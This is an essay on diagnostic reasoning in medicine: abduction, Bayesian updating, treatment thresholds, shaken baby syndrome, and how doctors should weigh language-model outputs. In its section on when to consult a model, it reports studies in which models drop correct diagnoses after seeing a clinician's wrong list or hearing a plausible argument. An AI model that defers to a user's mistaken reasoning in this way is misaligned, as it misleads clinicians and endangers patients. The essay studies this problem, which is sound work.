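Doctors aren't always wrong to stop looking for further diagnoses early. In *Strategies in Abduction*, Stanley and Nyrup (2020) distinguish generating diagnostic hypotheses, choosing which to pursue, and evaluating how probable they are given the evidence. Doctors can't think of a good hypothesis at will, but they can choose when and how to look for more and when to stop, and Stanley and Nyrup argue that they can make these choices well or badly. The aim is a manageable set of hypotheses worth testing at that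 point, and the most probable hypothesis isn't always the one most worth testing.

Nyrup's thesis describes in full a case that Stanley, a pathologist, wrote from his clinical experience. A 54-year-old man is walking downstairs to breakfast when he feels a sudden pain behind his breastbone, which spreads to his left shoulder and back. At the hospital, he has a very soft heart murmur. The emergency doctor suspects acute coronary syndrome, a sudden restriction of the blood supply to the heart, and orders an electrocardiogram and a blood test for enzymes that damaged heart muscle releases.

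At this point she has only one hypothesis. Stanley and Nyrup think she is right not to take time to draw up a longer list, because the syndrome is the most common cause of such pain in men of his age in that region, it can kill, and the two tests could quickly confirm it.

Both tests come back negative. She doesn't drop her first idea, since the disease often looks atypical, and orders the tests repeated in two hours. But she also starts to look for alternatives systematically, asking what else could cause the pain, which of these diseases would be most dangerous to miss, and which she could test for and treat. She thinks of Chagas disease, a parasitic infection, but sets it aside as too rare in the United States. She keeps four possibilities: a blood clot in the lung, damage to the aorta (the main artery from the heart), inflammation of the sac around the heart, and acid reflux.

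She orders a CT scan to look for the clot. The scan shows no clot, but the aorta is 4.3 centimetres wide near the heart, where the normal maximum is about 3.9. A cardiologist finds this worrying but still thinks a coronary problem is most likely, and the two doctors send the man by helicopter to a surgical unit for a stent or a bypass. When they arrive, the cardiologist reviews the findings, listens to the murmur again, and asks himself what could explain both the murmur and the wide aorta. He realises that the wall of the aorta may have torn. Surgeons repair the tear, and the man goes home a week later.

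The murmur was there from the beginning, but nobody treated it as important until the cardiologist was looking for something that would explain it. The list of findings and the list of diseases therefore develop together. The CT scan was a good choice partly because it would show the aorta whether or not there was a clot. Stanley and Nyrup complain that the usual mathematical models of testing leave out this kind of benefit. They compare the doctor to a chess player, who judges a move by the strategy it belongs to.

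The emergency doctor's decisions are easier to approve of because the case ended well. Stanley and Nyrup give no general rule for when to stop looking for other diagnoses, and leave much to the doctor's experience. Their account still distinguishes the emergency doctor from one who settles on a diagnosis too early. Both may begin with one diagnosis, but she chose tests that could count against it, and widened her search when they did.

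### How doctors think of candidates

Psychologists usually describe two interacting processes in diagnosis. According to *Perception of the usability and implementation of a metacognitive mnemonic*, doctors generate hypotheses mainly by fast pattern recognition, matching the patient to mental models of diseases called "illness scripts". They then evaluate the competing hypotheses more slowly and analytically, which can change how they see the patient and so bring other scripts to mind.

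This broadly resembles Lipton's two filters, but matching a patient to a script is not obviously a judgement about explanation. A doctor who has seen hundreds of cases of shingles may recognise the rash at a glance, without considering other diseases or asking what the virus would explain. That looks more like extrapolating from earlier patients. Lipton could accept this, because he claimed only that inference to the best explanation is one important kind of inference. His account fits better when recognition fails or suggests several diseases. *Selecting clinical diagnoses* similarly recommends "inference to a lovely explanation" as one of several strategies, alongside calculating probabilities, that an experienced clinician can use to narrow the list.

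Nyrup argues instead that a hypothesis's loveliness, the understanding it would provide, is a reason to pursue it but not to accept it. On this view, the cardiologist was right to take the torn aorta seriously because it would explain so much, but only further evidence could show that the aorta had torn. Some psychological experiments described in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy support his caution. In some, people who could think of an explanation for a possible event overestimated the chance that it would happen. In others, people greatly overrated the probability of simple explanations. A doctor's early guess may therefore seem more probable than it is just because it makes sense of the case.

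### Language models as a source of candidates

Computer programs that list possible diagnoses have existed for decades. In 2017 Nyrup reported that many experienced physicians found them of limited use, because the lists were too long for an emergency and doctors did not know how the programs weighed the symptoms. Large language models, which developers train on vast amounts of text to answer in ordinary language, have since done much better.

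Brodeur, Buckley and colleagues (2024), in *Superhuman performance of a large language model on the reasoning tasks*, gave OpenAI's model o1-preview 143 difficult cases from the *New England Journal of Medicine*. Two physicians compared its lists of possible diagnoses with the published diagnoses. The model listed the correct diagnosis in 78.3% of cases and ranked it first in 52%. Its training data may have included some of these cases, so the researchers compared cases from before and after its training cutoff. It listed the correct diagnosis in 79.8% of the earlier cases and 73.5% of the later ones, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

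Such a figure is more impressive when the list is short. *Evaluation of large language models as a diagnostic aid* (Ríos-Hoyo, Shan and colleagues, 2024) reports an earlier test on 75 hospital cases. The expert physicians who discussed the cases named nearly 17 diagnoses each on average, and OpenAI's GPT-4 named about 15, but GPT-4 put the correct diagnosis first in only 22% of cases. An exhaustive list would never be a "bad lot", since it would always include the correct diagnosis, but it would leave the doctor with almost all the diagnostic work.

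Brodeur and colleagues also compared the model o1 with two physicians on real emergency patients, using the records available at three points in each patient's care. The raters did not know who had written which list. *Large language model tops physicians on complex diagnostic reasoning tasks* (epocrates, 2026) summarises the figures for 76 patients from the final paper, which appeared in *Science* in 2026. At the first assessment, when the least information was available, the model named the correct diagnosis or something very close to it in 67.1% of cases, compared with 50.0% and 55.3% for the two physicians. In a separate set of practice cases, o1-preview did not include significantly more of the diseases that a doctor must not miss than physicians did.

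Rao, Esmail and colleagues (2026) were much more pessimistic in *Large Language Model Performance and Clinical Reasoning Tasks*. They tested 21 models on 29 cases from a medical manual. For each case, the models had to give a differential diagnosis, then tests, a final diagnosis and treatment. The models usually got the final diagnosis right, but their failure rates on the differential were often above 80%. Rao and colleagues conclude that language models settle on single answers too soon, whereas clinicians keep several possibilities open and refine their lists.

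Much of the disagreement comes from the scoring. Suppose the manual's answer contains pneumonia, tuberculosis, lung cancer and a blood clot in the lung, and a model lists the first three and adds bronchitis. If the patient has tuberculosis, Brodeur and colleagues would count this list as a success because it includes the true disease, but Rao and colleagues would count it as a failure because they gave full credit only to lists with every correct option and no incorrect one. Measured by the proportion they got right, the models' overall accuracy was between 81% and 90%, so many of the failed answers may have been nearly right. A list could also fail because it included extra diseases, so a high failure rate does not by itself show premature closure.

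Rao and colleagues also left the models' optional reasoning settings off. Their results show that a model's list often differs from an expert's, which matters if a doctor intends to treat the list as complete. But the study did not test doctors on the same cases, so it does not show that doctors would do better. Brodeur and colleagues' results are the better guide to whether a model can suggest a disease the doctor has missed.

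Later tests are mostly encouraging. In *Clinician input steers AI toward accurate and harmful recommendations*, Lopez, Everett and colleagues (2026) tested GPT-5 on 61 *New England Journal* cases. It listed the correct diagnosis in 75.5% of runs without extra reasoning and in about 82.5% with it. In primary care, *Performance of Clinical AI System and Physicians and Frontier Language Models* (2026) compared the Doctorina system with eight physicians. Doctorina's first diagnosis was correct more often than the physicians' in each of five groups of cases, by 10.0 to 46.7 percentage points. On a broader measure that also gave credit for other diagnoses on the reference list, its lead was 0 to 33.3 points.

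Pietarinen and Stanley deny that machines perform genuine abduction, arguing that machines do not produce novel ideas about diagnoses. They may be right about diseases that nobody has described, which none of these experiments tested. But the diagnoses doctors consider are mostly known diseases that they recall at the right moment, and language models are evidently good at suggesting those. Their suggestions can improve a poor list of possible diagnoses, whether or not we call this abduction.

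### When to consult the model

A model is most useful as a source of candidates when it suggests diseases the doctor has not considered. Lopez and colleagues tested whether models still do this when given the doctor's reasoning. They gave 21 versions of eight models each case alone, then again with an expert's list of diagnoses and next steps and an instruction to carry out their own analysis. The share of runs in which the model's list had at least three diagnoses in common with the expert's rose from 65.8% without the expert's list to 93.5% with it.

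The expert's list always contained the correct diagnosis, and the models included it more often after seeing the list, by 20.4 percentage points on average. Some of this improvement must be copying, but the experiment cannot show how much. The researchers then replaced the expert's list with a bad lot, a list that a less experienced doctor might have written, without the correct diagnosis. The models now included the correct diagnosis less often than when they had worked alone, by 5.4 points on average. The drop was 29.8 points for GPT-4o, an older model, and 10.4 for GPT-5 without extra reasoning, while Gemini 3 Pro's results hardly changed.

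Arguing with a model afterwards is not a reliable remedy. When GPT-4o had chosen the wrong diagnosis, a good argument always made it switch to the right one, but when it had chosen the right diagnosis, it switched to a plausible wrong one 97% of the time. GPT-5 with extra reasoning rarely switched in either direction, so good arguments seldom corrected its mistakes. Adding a statement that the doctor was not confident in the reasoning was simpler and worked better. The three models the researchers tried this on recovered most or all of the accuracy they had lost, and they still benefited from the expert's list.

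Lopez and colleagues advise doctors who use easily swayed models to ask for the model's list before giving their own. The advice seems sound for other models too, since agreement is weak evidence when one party has seen the other's answer. But a doctor who reads the model's list first may also be swayed, as participants in the simulator trial were swayed by the diagnosis they started with. It is probably best for the doctor to write down a list first, keep it from the model, and then compare the two.

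The model's list still depends partly on the doctor, who usually chooses which findings to give it. Nyrup notes that neither a person nor a computer can consider a piece of evidence until someone has recognised it as evidence. If the doctor leaves out the patient's ten-kilogram weight loss because it seemed irrelevant, the model has less evidence for tuberculosis.

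## Comparing the diagnoses and deciding when to act

Two diseases on a doctor's list can explain the same symptoms, so the doctor has to find something that distinguishes them. *Explanatory Dialogues and Digital Medicine* (Bodlović, Lewiński and colleagues, 2024) discusses such a case from Spain's entrance exam for specialist medical training. Volunteer doctors write explanations of the right and wrong answers to the exam's questions, and *CasiMedicos-Arg* (Sviridova, Yeginbergen and colleagues, 2024) presents 558 of these explanations, marked up to show which statements support or attack which conclusions.

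### The woman with dark urine

A 32-year-old woman who has had cerebral palsy since birth comes to an emergency department. For a few days she has had dark urine, a high fever and a dry cough. Her white blood cell count is 16,900 per cubic millimetre, above the normal maximum of about 11,000. Under the microscope, her red cells vary in size, many are spherical, and many are young cells that the bone marrow has just released. There are no blasts, the immature white cells that multiply in acute leukaemia. Her blood also contains a panagglutinin, an antibody that makes red cells from almost any donor clump together.

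The accepted answer is a respiratory infection together with autoimmune haemolytic anaemia, in which the immune system destroys the body's own red cells. Bodlović and colleagues imagine that a diagnostic program gives this answer and a doctor asks why the patient could not have acute leukaemia, which would also explain the dark urine, fever and cough.

| Finding | Haemolytic anaemia with an infection | Acute leukaemia |
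|---|---|---|
| Dark urine | Explained by the destruction of red cells | Could be explained by bleeding |
| Fever and cough | Explained by the infection | Explained, since leukaemia weakens the body's defences |
| Spherical red cells | Explained | Not explained |
| Many young red cells | Explained | Not explained |
| No blasts | Expected | Surprising |
| Panagglutinin | Explained | Not explained |

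Bodlović and colleagues base the choice on the last two rows. Haemolytic anaemia does not explain why the woman has no blasts, since hardly anyone without leukaemia has them. Their absence matters because it would be surprising in someone with leukaemia, though it is not decisive, since some patients with acute leukaemia have few blasts in their blood even when their bone marrow is full of them. The panagglutinin is a different kind of evidence, because the anaemia does explain it. A doctor who still diagnosed leukaemia would have to assume that the blasts had not reached the blood and that something else had produced the antibody, and Norton would call these assumptions evidential debts.

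Bodlović and colleagues think that a doctor who asks "Why not leukaemia?" wants a reason to believe the diagnosis, and wants to understand it only as far as that helps to get it right. It helps to ask what the woman's blood would look like if she had leukaemia, because the doctor can check her blood. It would not help to know whether the diagnosis would change if she had once been a drug addict, because she was not.

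The physician Huw Llewelyn calls this kind of comparison reasoning by probable elimination. The doctor starts from a finding that has a short list of causes and picks one of them. For each of the others, the doctor looks for another finding that is common in the chosen disease and rare in that rival. Different rivals may need different evidence. In hereditary spherocytosis, for example, people are born with fragile, spherical red cells, and an infection can bring on dark urine. The panagglutinin can distinguish autoimmune anaemia from this disease, but the spherical cells and the absence of blasts cannot. The method resembles Bird's Holmesian inference, except that the doctor only has to show that the rivals are improbable.

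### What a known mechanism adds

The table depends on knowing how each disease produces its effects. In the most common form of autoimmune haemolytic anaemia, antibodies attach to red cells. The spleen strips pieces from the coated cells, which leaves them spherical, and then destroys them. The breakdown products darken the urine, and the bone marrow releases young red cells to replace those lost. A doctor who knows this can see four of the woman's findings as stages of one process. Leukaemia usually crowds out red-cell production in the marrow, so the doctor would expect few young red cells.

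*Grading the Quality of Evidence of Mechanisms* (Dragulinescu, 2018) builds on the thesis of the philosophers Federica Russo and Jon Williamson that a causal claim in medicine needs evidence of a mechanism as well as evidence from population studies. For example, patients with stomach ulcers often carry the bacterium *Helicobacter pylori*. Laboratory studies of how the bacterium affects stomach cells rule out coincidence. But the bacterium might also set off other processes that protect the stomach, so population studies are needed to show how much difference infection makes overall.

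A doctor can know that a mechanism exists without knowing that it has acted in this patient. Many people carry *Helicobacter* without ever having an ulcer, so finding it in a man with stomach pain doesn't establish why he is in pain. Knowing the mechanism helps mainly because the doctor can work out what else to look for. Someone who knew only that dark urine often goes with haemolytic anaemia would have no reason to look for antibodies.

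Dragulinescu discusses criteria that Brendan Clarke and colleagues published in 2014 for judging evidence of a mechanism. The evidence is better if independent methods and independent research groups confirm it, if researchers have found most of the steps, if similar mechanisms are known elsewhere, and if the process occurs under a wide range of conditions. Dragulinescu argues that inference to the best explanation justifies these criteria. Contamination might explain one laboratory's report of an antibody, but if three laboratories using different methods all report it, the best explanation is usually that the antibody is there.

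The criteria concern what philosophers call the weight of evidence, which is roughly how much good evidence there is. This differs from the balance of evidence, which is how strongly it favours one side. A small, careless study can strongly favour a hypothesis and still have little weight.

### When both diseases may be present

A doctor would be wrong to insist on a single diagnosis for the woman with dark urine. The infection explains her cough, and the anaemia explains her urine and the appearance of her red cells. Either could explain her fever, since severe autoimmune haemolytic anaemia can cause fever, according to the MSD Manual's *Autoimmune Hemolytic Anemia*.

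The two conditions may be connected. Aird's *When a Cold Turns the Eyes Yellow* describes a 74-year-old woman with cold agglutinin disease, in which antibodies attack red blood cells in the cold. She had lived with it for years when an infection set off three days of fatigue, jaundice and dark urine. If something similar happened to the younger woman, her infection also helps explain why she fell ill this week rather than last.

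When two diseases can coexist, the competing hypotheses are that the patient has neither, only the first, only the second, or both. "Both" always explains at least as many findings as either disease alone, so a doctor who only counted the findings each hypothesis explains would tend to diagnose too many diseases. The rules of probability limit this, because a patient cannot be more likely to have both diseases than to have one of them, with or without the other.

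The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy recounts a general objection that van Fraassen based on this point. He held that a better explanation must say more and so has more ways of being false, which means that being a better explanation cannot make a theory more probable. This is right when one hypothesis merely adds something to another, as "anaemia and an infection" does to "anaemia". But for this patient, "anaemia and an infection" is more probable than "leukaemia", which isn't part of it.

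In practice, the doctor can assess each disease separately. Confirming one makes the other less likely mainly when both could explain the same finding. If an X-ray showed pneumonia, the doctor would have less reason to blame the fever on anaemia, but the dark urine would still need another explanation.

Fedyk, Draughon Moret and Sawyer (2023), in *Inference to the best action and its basis in clinical expertise*, consider it a deep mistake to think of differential diagnosis only as elimination. Their example is congestive heart failure, which has no single cause or test and can damage other organs, such as the kidneys. A doctor who has ruled out everything else still has to work out how this patient's heart is failing and what other illnesses the patient has. Fedyk and colleagues compare the resulting diagnosis to a model of the patient's body, which the doctor keeps revising as the patient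 gets better or worse.

### Bayes' theorem

A ranking doesn't tell the doctor how confident to be in the top-ranked diagnosis. For that, doctors can use Bayes' theorem, a rule for revising probabilities in the light of new evidence. It is simplest when stated in odds. If one in five patients like this one has a certain disease, the probability is 20% and the odds are 1 to 4, or 1/4. The theorem then says:

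odds after the test = odds before the test × likelihood ratio.

The likelihood ratio is how many times more probable the result is if the patient has the disease than if not. Suppose the test has a sensitivity of 90%, meaning that 90% of patients with the disease test positive. Suppose it also has a specificity of 90%, meaning that 90% of patients without the disease test negative, so the other 10% test positive. The likelihood ratio of a positive result is 0.90/0.10 = 9. The odds after a positive result are therefore

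1/4 × 9 = 9/4,

and odds of 9 to 4 are a probability of 9/13, or about 69%.

We can check this by counting. Out of 1,000 such patients, 200 have the disease, and 180 of them test positive. Of the 800 without it, 80 also test positive. So 180 of the 260 positive results, or 69%, are correct. A negative result has a likelihood ratio of 0.10/0.90 = 1/9 and lowers the probability of disease to about 3%.

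The probability of disease after a positive result depends heavily on how common the disease is among similar patients. If only 1% of them had it, the same positive result would raise the probability to just 8%. A doctor who took "90% accurate" to mean "90% certain" would greatly overestimate these patients' chance of having the disease.

Doctors can also use the theorem to compare two diseases. Suppose that nearly everyone with haemolytic anaemia lacks blasts, but only one in ten patients with acute leukaemia does. The absence of blasts would then multiply the odds of anaemia over leukaemia by about ten. This is a numerical version of Lipton's contrastive question. Further findings multiply the odds again, but the doctor must not count the same evidence twice. The spherical cells and the panagglutinin both come from the woman's antibodies, so they are not independent evidence.

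*Abduction and Bayesianism in Medical Diagnosis* (Gillies, 2010) describes a case in which this approach worked very well. In 1972, F. T. de Dombal and colleagues reported on a computer system for diagnosing patients with sudden abdominal pain at a hospital in Leeds. The system used Bayes' theorem with probabilities estimated from a large sample of earlier patients. Among 304 patients admitted in 1971, its diagnosis was correct in 91.8% of cases, compared with 79.6% for the senior clinician.

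Gillies points out that the problem suited the method, because almost all the patients had one of seven conditions, and in most cases the doctors later found out which, often by operating. He contrasts it with the case of a sixty-year-old woman with various neurological symptoms. She was finally diagnosed with degeneration of part of the brain caused by thyroid cancer, which was so unusual that nobody could have listed it in advance and given it a probability. Her doctors proposed and tested one hypothesis after another, and they looked for a tumour in her thyroid because it had once been overactive.

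Doctors can combine the two methods, as Gillies suggests. They can use abduction to think of possible diagnoses, take the starting probabilities from medical statistics, and then apply Bayes' theorem. Ruling out a disease is the special case in which its probability falls to zero.

### Whether a good explanation deserves extra credit

Bayes' theorem contains no term for explanation. Van Fraassen argued that explaining the findings especially well cannot make a disease more probable than the theorem implies. He reasoned that a rule for rewarding good explanations is redundant if it always agrees with the theorem, and that anyone who follows a rule that sometimes disagrees will accept a set of bets that is certain to lose money.

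To see how, take the disease with a starting probability of 20% and the test with a likelihood ratio of 9. Bayes' theorem gives 69% after a positive result, but suppose the doctor finds the explanation so satisfying that she always adds a bonus and goes up to 80%. A bookmaker who knows this can offer her three bets, each at a price that she considers fair at the time:

1. Before the test, she sells the bookmaker a ticket for £69.23. She must pay £100 if the patient tests positive and has the disease. If the test is negative, she returns the £69.23 and the bet is off.
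2. Also before the test, she pays £2.80 for a ticket that pays her £10.77 if the test is positive. This is fair because 26% of such patients test positive, and 26% of £10.77 is £2.80.
3. If the test is positive, she pays £80 for a ticket that pays her £100 if the patient has the disease.

If the test is negative, she loses £2.80. If it is positive, the two £100 tickets cancel out whether or not the patient is ill, but she paid £80 for one and received £69.23 for the other, a loss of £10.77. The second bet then pays her exactly £10.77, but it cost her £2.80, so she loses £2.80 whatever the test result.

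Philosophers call such a set of bets a Dutch book. The same inconsistency could affect medical treatment. Suppose an operation is worthwhile only if the probability of disease is above 75%. Before the test, the doctor would plan not to operate even if the result were positive. After a positive result, she would operate, although her plan had already allowed for that result.

Several philosophers have replied that a gain of one kind may justify a guaranteed loss of another. Douven has argued that a rule with a bonus for good explanations may give the true hypothesis a high probability sooner than Bayes' theorem does, so a doctor who followed it might start the right treatment earlier. He also argues that we cannot judge a rule for changing beliefs incoherent in isolation, because whether someone loses money also depends on how they choose their bets. He has described a coherent set of rules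 that includes a bonus for explanation.

These replies show that a bonus need not be irrational, but they don't show that doctors should add one. A bonus would help doctors reach the right diagnosis sooner only if the best explanation were usually the true one. Otherwise they would settle on a wrong diagnosis sooner. Some evidence is encouraging, though it doesn't come from people diagnosing patients. In experiments by Douven and Jonah Schupbach, explanation led people to assign probabilities that departed from Bayes' theorem, and those who gave explanation more weight tended to be more accurate.

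Lipton thought that explanation could help people estimate the probabilities that go into Bayes' theorem, without giving better explanations a bonus in probability. The theorem is a rule for revising probabilities, but it doesn't supply the ones needed to apply it. For example, no table of statistics lists how often people with leukaemia have dark urine, a dry cough, spherical red cells and no blasts all at once. A doctor can still think through how leukaemia would produce each finding and judge that the combination would be very rare.

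The Stanford Encyclopedia raises a difficulty for this proposal. If someone already gives the best explanations high starting probabilities, for no particular reason, it is unclear what Lipton would have them change. Some Bayesians would add that we should not use Bayes's theorem at all unless we can determine the probabilities with some precision. That may be good advice for a scientist who can wait for more data, but a doctor in an emergency department has to decide with the information available.

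*Medical Mechanisms and the Resilience of Probabilities* (2018), an article that is also part of Dragulinescu's thesis, defends another role for explanation. Two doctors may both put the probability of a disease at 70%, one because of a correlation and the other because she also has good evidence of the mechanism. Even without raising her probability, the evidence of the mechanism makes it more resilient, which means that new evidence should change it less.

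Lipton's view seems the most useful one for doctors. When someone has counted enough similar patients, as in Leeds, the doctor should use those figures without giving any disease a bonus for explaining the symptoms well. For patients like the woman with the neurological symptoms, there is nothing to count, so thinking about explanations is probably the best way to estimate how likely each disease is.

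### When to treat

Even an accurate probability does not tell the doctor whether to treat. That also depends on how much good the treatment does to patients who have the disease and how much harm it does to those who don't. Let p be the probability of disease, B the benefit of treating someone who has it, and H the harm of treating someone who does not. On average, treating does more good than harm if

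p × B > (1 − p) × H,

which is equivalent to

p > H/(H + B).

The right-hand side is the treatment threshold. If the benefit is three times the harm, the threshold is 1/(1 + 3), or 25%. The patient with a 20% probability of disease falls just below it, so the doctor should not treat yet. A positive test raises the probability to 69%, so the doctor should then treat.

Doctors can also use the threshold to decide when a test is worth doing. If the probability of disease is 1%, a positive result raises it only to 8%, which is still below the threshold, so the doctor should withhold treatment whatever the result. If the probability is 90%, the doctor should treat even after a negative result, because 50% is still above the threshold. In both cases the test cannot change the decision about this disease, but it may reveal something else, which is Stanley and Nyrup's objection to such models.

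Treating a disease is different from accepting it as the diagnosis. If the treatment threshold is 25%, a doctor should treat a patient who has a 30% probability of disease, even though the patient probably doesn't have it. The doctor should also keep looking for the real cause, and should not record the disease as established. A doctor may also be certain that an old man has a slow-growing prostate cancer but leave it untreated, because treatment would do him more harm than good.

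Since each action has its own harm and benefit, each also has its own threshold. A small chance of leukaemia might justify taking a sample of the woman's bone marrow, but it would not justify chemotherapy.

Fedyk and colleagues go further and describe expert diagnosis as "inference to the best action". When a patient's heart stops, a hospital team begins chest compressions at once, while the physician in charge is still considering the cause. Fedyk and colleagues also stress that the right treatment depends on the patient's beliefs and other illnesses, and on the available staff and equipment. We could count these factors as part of the harm and benefit in the formula, but nobody has time to calculate them during a cardiac arrest.

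Surgeons who lower their threshold for operating will miss fewer cases of appendicitis but remove more healthy appendices. In Leeds, the clinicians performed more than twenty unnecessary operations and delayed surgery for six patients who did have appendicitis. According to de Dombal and colleagues, following the computer would have meant six unnecessary operations and no delays. Changing the threshold alone would not reduce both kinds of mistake, so the computer must have been better at distinguishing patients with appendicitis from those without it.

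### Shaken baby syndrome

Treating a diagnosis as established when it is only worth considering can do great harm. Binney (2023), in *Methods of Inference and Shaken Baby Syndrome*, argues that this may have happened with infants who have bleeding between the brain and the skull, bleeding in the retina and brain damage, but no outward head injury and no history of a serious accident. Many doctors hold that, once they have excluded a few other causes, the cause is almost always assault. Courts have relied on this view to convict people and to take children from their parents.

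Binney traces the view to papers that C. Henry Kempe, Norman Guthkelch and John Caffey published between 1962 and 1974. The three men described infants they believed, often on strong evidence, to be victims of assault. Guthkelch, for example, found bleeding around the brain in 13 of 23 such infants, five of whom showed no sign of a blow to the head. Shaking seemed a good explanation, because experiments on primates had shown that whipping the head back and forth could cause this kind of bleeding without any impact. Shaking would also explain why the bleeding was often on both sides, and why some infants had broken upper arms, where an adult might have held them.

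These studies give some idea of how often assaulted infants have the bleeding, but not of how often infants with the bleeding have been assaulted, because the researchers hardly looked at infants who had it for other reasons. Binney compares confusing the two to inferring that yellow things are bananas because ripe bananas are yellow. Suppose half of assaulted infants have the bleeding. If 1% of other sick infants have it, the likelihood ratio is 50, but if 10% do, it is 5.

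Kempe and Guthkelch concluded only that doctors should consider assault. This was an abduction in the sense used here, and Binney thinks it was a good one. Caffey went further, though he called his evidence "manifestly incomplete and circumstantial". By 1984, Stephen Ludwig and Matt Warman were using the signs to identify shaken infants. In their twenty cases, only three parents admitted shaking the child, each while trying to revive it. In eight other cases, the parents described a recent accident, which the researchers apparently did not think could explain the bleeding.

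Once doctors use the signs to diagnose abuse, further studies can seem to confirm the rule. Suppose 100 infants have the bleeding and 60 of them are victims of assault. If doctors diagnose abuse in all 100 because of the bleeding, a study that relies on their diagnoses will find that the signs are right 100% of the time, and it would find the same if only 20 were victims.

Doctors who defend the diagnosis respond by citing studies in which a combination of three or more of the typical features correctly indicated abuse 85% of the time, and another in which bleeding with no history of trauma did so every time. They accept that there are exceptions and that doctors must look for them. One defender, Sandeep Narang, also argues that the belief cannot have begun with circular reasoning, because doctors did not always hold it and something in the early studies must have persuaded them.

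Binney agrees that the belief began with real observations, but these are not sufficient. The high percentages are convincing only if the researchers established abuse independently of the signs. He suggests that the evidence would be much stronger if researchers searched thoroughly among infants who had definitely not been abused and did not find the same bleeding.

He is also troubled by how doctors responded to new evidence. In 1987 Ann-Christine Duhaime and colleagues built a model of an infant and found that even strong adults could not shake it hard enough to reach the estimated threshold for such bleeding. They concluded that the child's head must usually have struck something as well, and continued to regard the signs as evidence of assault. A defender can reasonably reply that shaking is not the only form of assault. But anyone who had accepted the rule because shaking explained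 the bleeding so well should have become less confident in the rule when shaking alone no longer seemed to explain the bleeding.

Most of these infants may still have been abused. Binney allows that later evidence may support a strong inference to the best explanation, and asks researchers to set out that inference explicitly and compare it with the alternatives. Until they do, the threshold still gives some guidance. Asking questions about a child's safety does limited harm and may save a life, so a doctor can be right to ask even when the probability of abuse is fairly low. A criminal conviction requires proof beyond reasonable doubt, so showing that abuse was worth investigating is not enough to convict.

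## Deciding what a model's output adds to the diagnosis

The doctor treating the man with the cough could interpret the high tuberculosis score from the hospital's model in at least four ways. The score could be a finding to weigh along with the fever and the shadow. It could add a new candidate to the list of possible diagnoses. It could be something like an expert's testimony, which the doctor believes on the expert's authority. Or it could be a clinical explanation of why the man is ill. One output can play several of these roles, but each requires the doctor to know different things.

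### A new candidate

A doctor who had not thought of tuberculosis can add it to the list of possible diagnoses without knowing how the model arrived at its score. The doctor only needs to know whether tuberculosis would explain the findings, how dangerous it would be to miss, and how to test for it. Even if the model responded to the wrong thing, the disease it suggests may be worth testing for.

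In *Intelligent Reasoning Cues*, Sivaraman, Mason and colleagues (2026) observed this with treatments. They asked 25 physicians training in intensive care to plan treatment for patients with sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. For one patient, 19 of the physicians saw AI output that mentioned diuretics, drugs that remove excess fluid. Twelve of them considered diuretics, compared with one of the six who worked without AI. The numbers are small, but mentioning the drugs seemed to be enough to make physicians consider them, whatever else the output included about them.

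Nine of the twelve went on to choose diuretics. The mention was not itself a reason to give the drugs, but the choice was fine if the physicians found their own reasons. One physician, for example, noticed that the patient had retained a lot of fluid and was breathing worse.

### A finding

Doctors rely on laboratory tests and MRI scans without knowing much of the chemistry or physics behind them. According to *Artificial Intelligence Should Genuinely Support Clinical Reasoning and Decision Making* (Sokol, Fackler and Vogt, 2025), doctors can do so safely because manufacturers, regulators and trained staff take responsibility for making the instruments work. A doctor who treats a model's output as another test result needs to know its likelihood ratio in patients similar to the one being diagnosed, and how far it repeats what the doctor already knows.

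It is easy to forget about repetition. Take the earlier patient with a 20% probability of disease, whose positive test had a likelihood ratio of 9 and raised the probability to 69%. The doctor now runs a model that also has a likelihood ratio of 9, and it indicates disease. If the model's errors are independent of the test's, Bayes' theorem gives

9/4 × 9 = 81/4,

or about 95%. But suppose that the test result was one of the model's inputs, and that the model simply repeats it. Then the doctor has learned nothing new, and the probability is still 69%.

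There are also cases in between. Of 1,000 such patients, 180 with the disease and 80 without it test positive. What matters is how many of these 260 the model also picks out:

| Relation of the model to the test | Picked out, with the disease | Picked out, without it | Probability of disease |
|---|---|---|---|
| Independent | 162 of 180 | 8 of 80 | 95% |
| Partly overlapping | 162 of 180 | 36 of 80 | 82% |
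| Repeats the test | 180 of 180 | 80 of 80 | 69% |

In all three rows, the model on its own could have a sensitivity and a specificity of 90%, so the doctor could not work out from its published accuracy which row applies. The doctor needs the model's likelihood ratio among patients who have already tested positive, which is 9 in the first row, 2 in the second and 1 in the third. If an operation is worthwhile only when the probability of disease is above 90%, a doctor who wrongly assumes independence will operate on a patient who should not have it.

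Amin, Bennouna and colleagues (2026), in *A Bayesian Framework for Human–AI Collaboration*, call this mistake correlation neglect and study its effects mathematically. They define the value of some information as the amount by which it would reduce the expected cost of wrong decisions if somebody used it perfectly. What a model A adds for a doctor who already has information H is then

v(A | H) = v(A, H) − v(H),

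the value of having both minus the value of H alone. The actual benefit is this amount minus whatever the doctor loses by using the output badly. Someone who ignores the overlap can lose more than the output was worth, and so decide worse with an informative model than with none.

A model's output can also be much more useful alongside other evidence than on its own. If the starting probability is 1%, one positive result with a likelihood ratio of 9 raises it to only 8%, below the treatment threshold of 25%, but two independent results of this kind raise it to 45%.

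Amin and colleagues also find that, when the overlap is large, a doctor using the model never does best. The unaided doctor does best if the model is weak, and the model alone does best if it is strong. This result assumes that doctors never learn to allow for the overlap, which is a good reason to tell them about it.

There is some evidence that doctors neglect the dependence between a model's predictions and their own information. *Learning from an Unknown DGP* (2026) reports a 2023 finding by Agarwal and colleagues that AI predictions did not improve radiologists' performance on average. The researchers attributed this to radiologists giving the predictions too little weight and ignoring the dependence. The first error makes doctors revise their judgment too little and the second can make them revise it too much, so simply advising them to trust the model more, or less, would not correct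 both.

When the doctor and the model disagree, the doctor also needs to know what evidence the model used. Suppose the doctor suspects tuberculosis because the man has lost ten kilograms, and the model gives a low score. Bodlović and colleagues point out that the doctor cannot tell which conclusion to give up without knowing whether the model used the doctor's evidence. If the model had only the X-ray, its low score is a reason to doubt that the shadow is tuberculosis, but the score does not reflect the weight loss.

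Sometimes the overlap is hidden in the training labels. Sokol and colleagues note that the current definition of sepsis in children requires a suspected infection, which in practice means a physician has ordered a test for microbes. A model trained on labels based on this definition would partly predict what physicians suspect. If its inputs include the test order, a high score may reflect the same suspicion that led a physician to order the test.

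### A simple model that is still hard to use

A model simple enough for a doctor to read does not always settle these questions, as Nyrup and Robinson (2022) show in *Explanatory pragmatism*. They hold that things are explainable only to a particular audience for a particular purpose. On their definition, someone can explain a system to an audience to the extent that they can give the audience the information it needs to draw the right inferences. The right inferences depend on the purposes that matter in the conversation.

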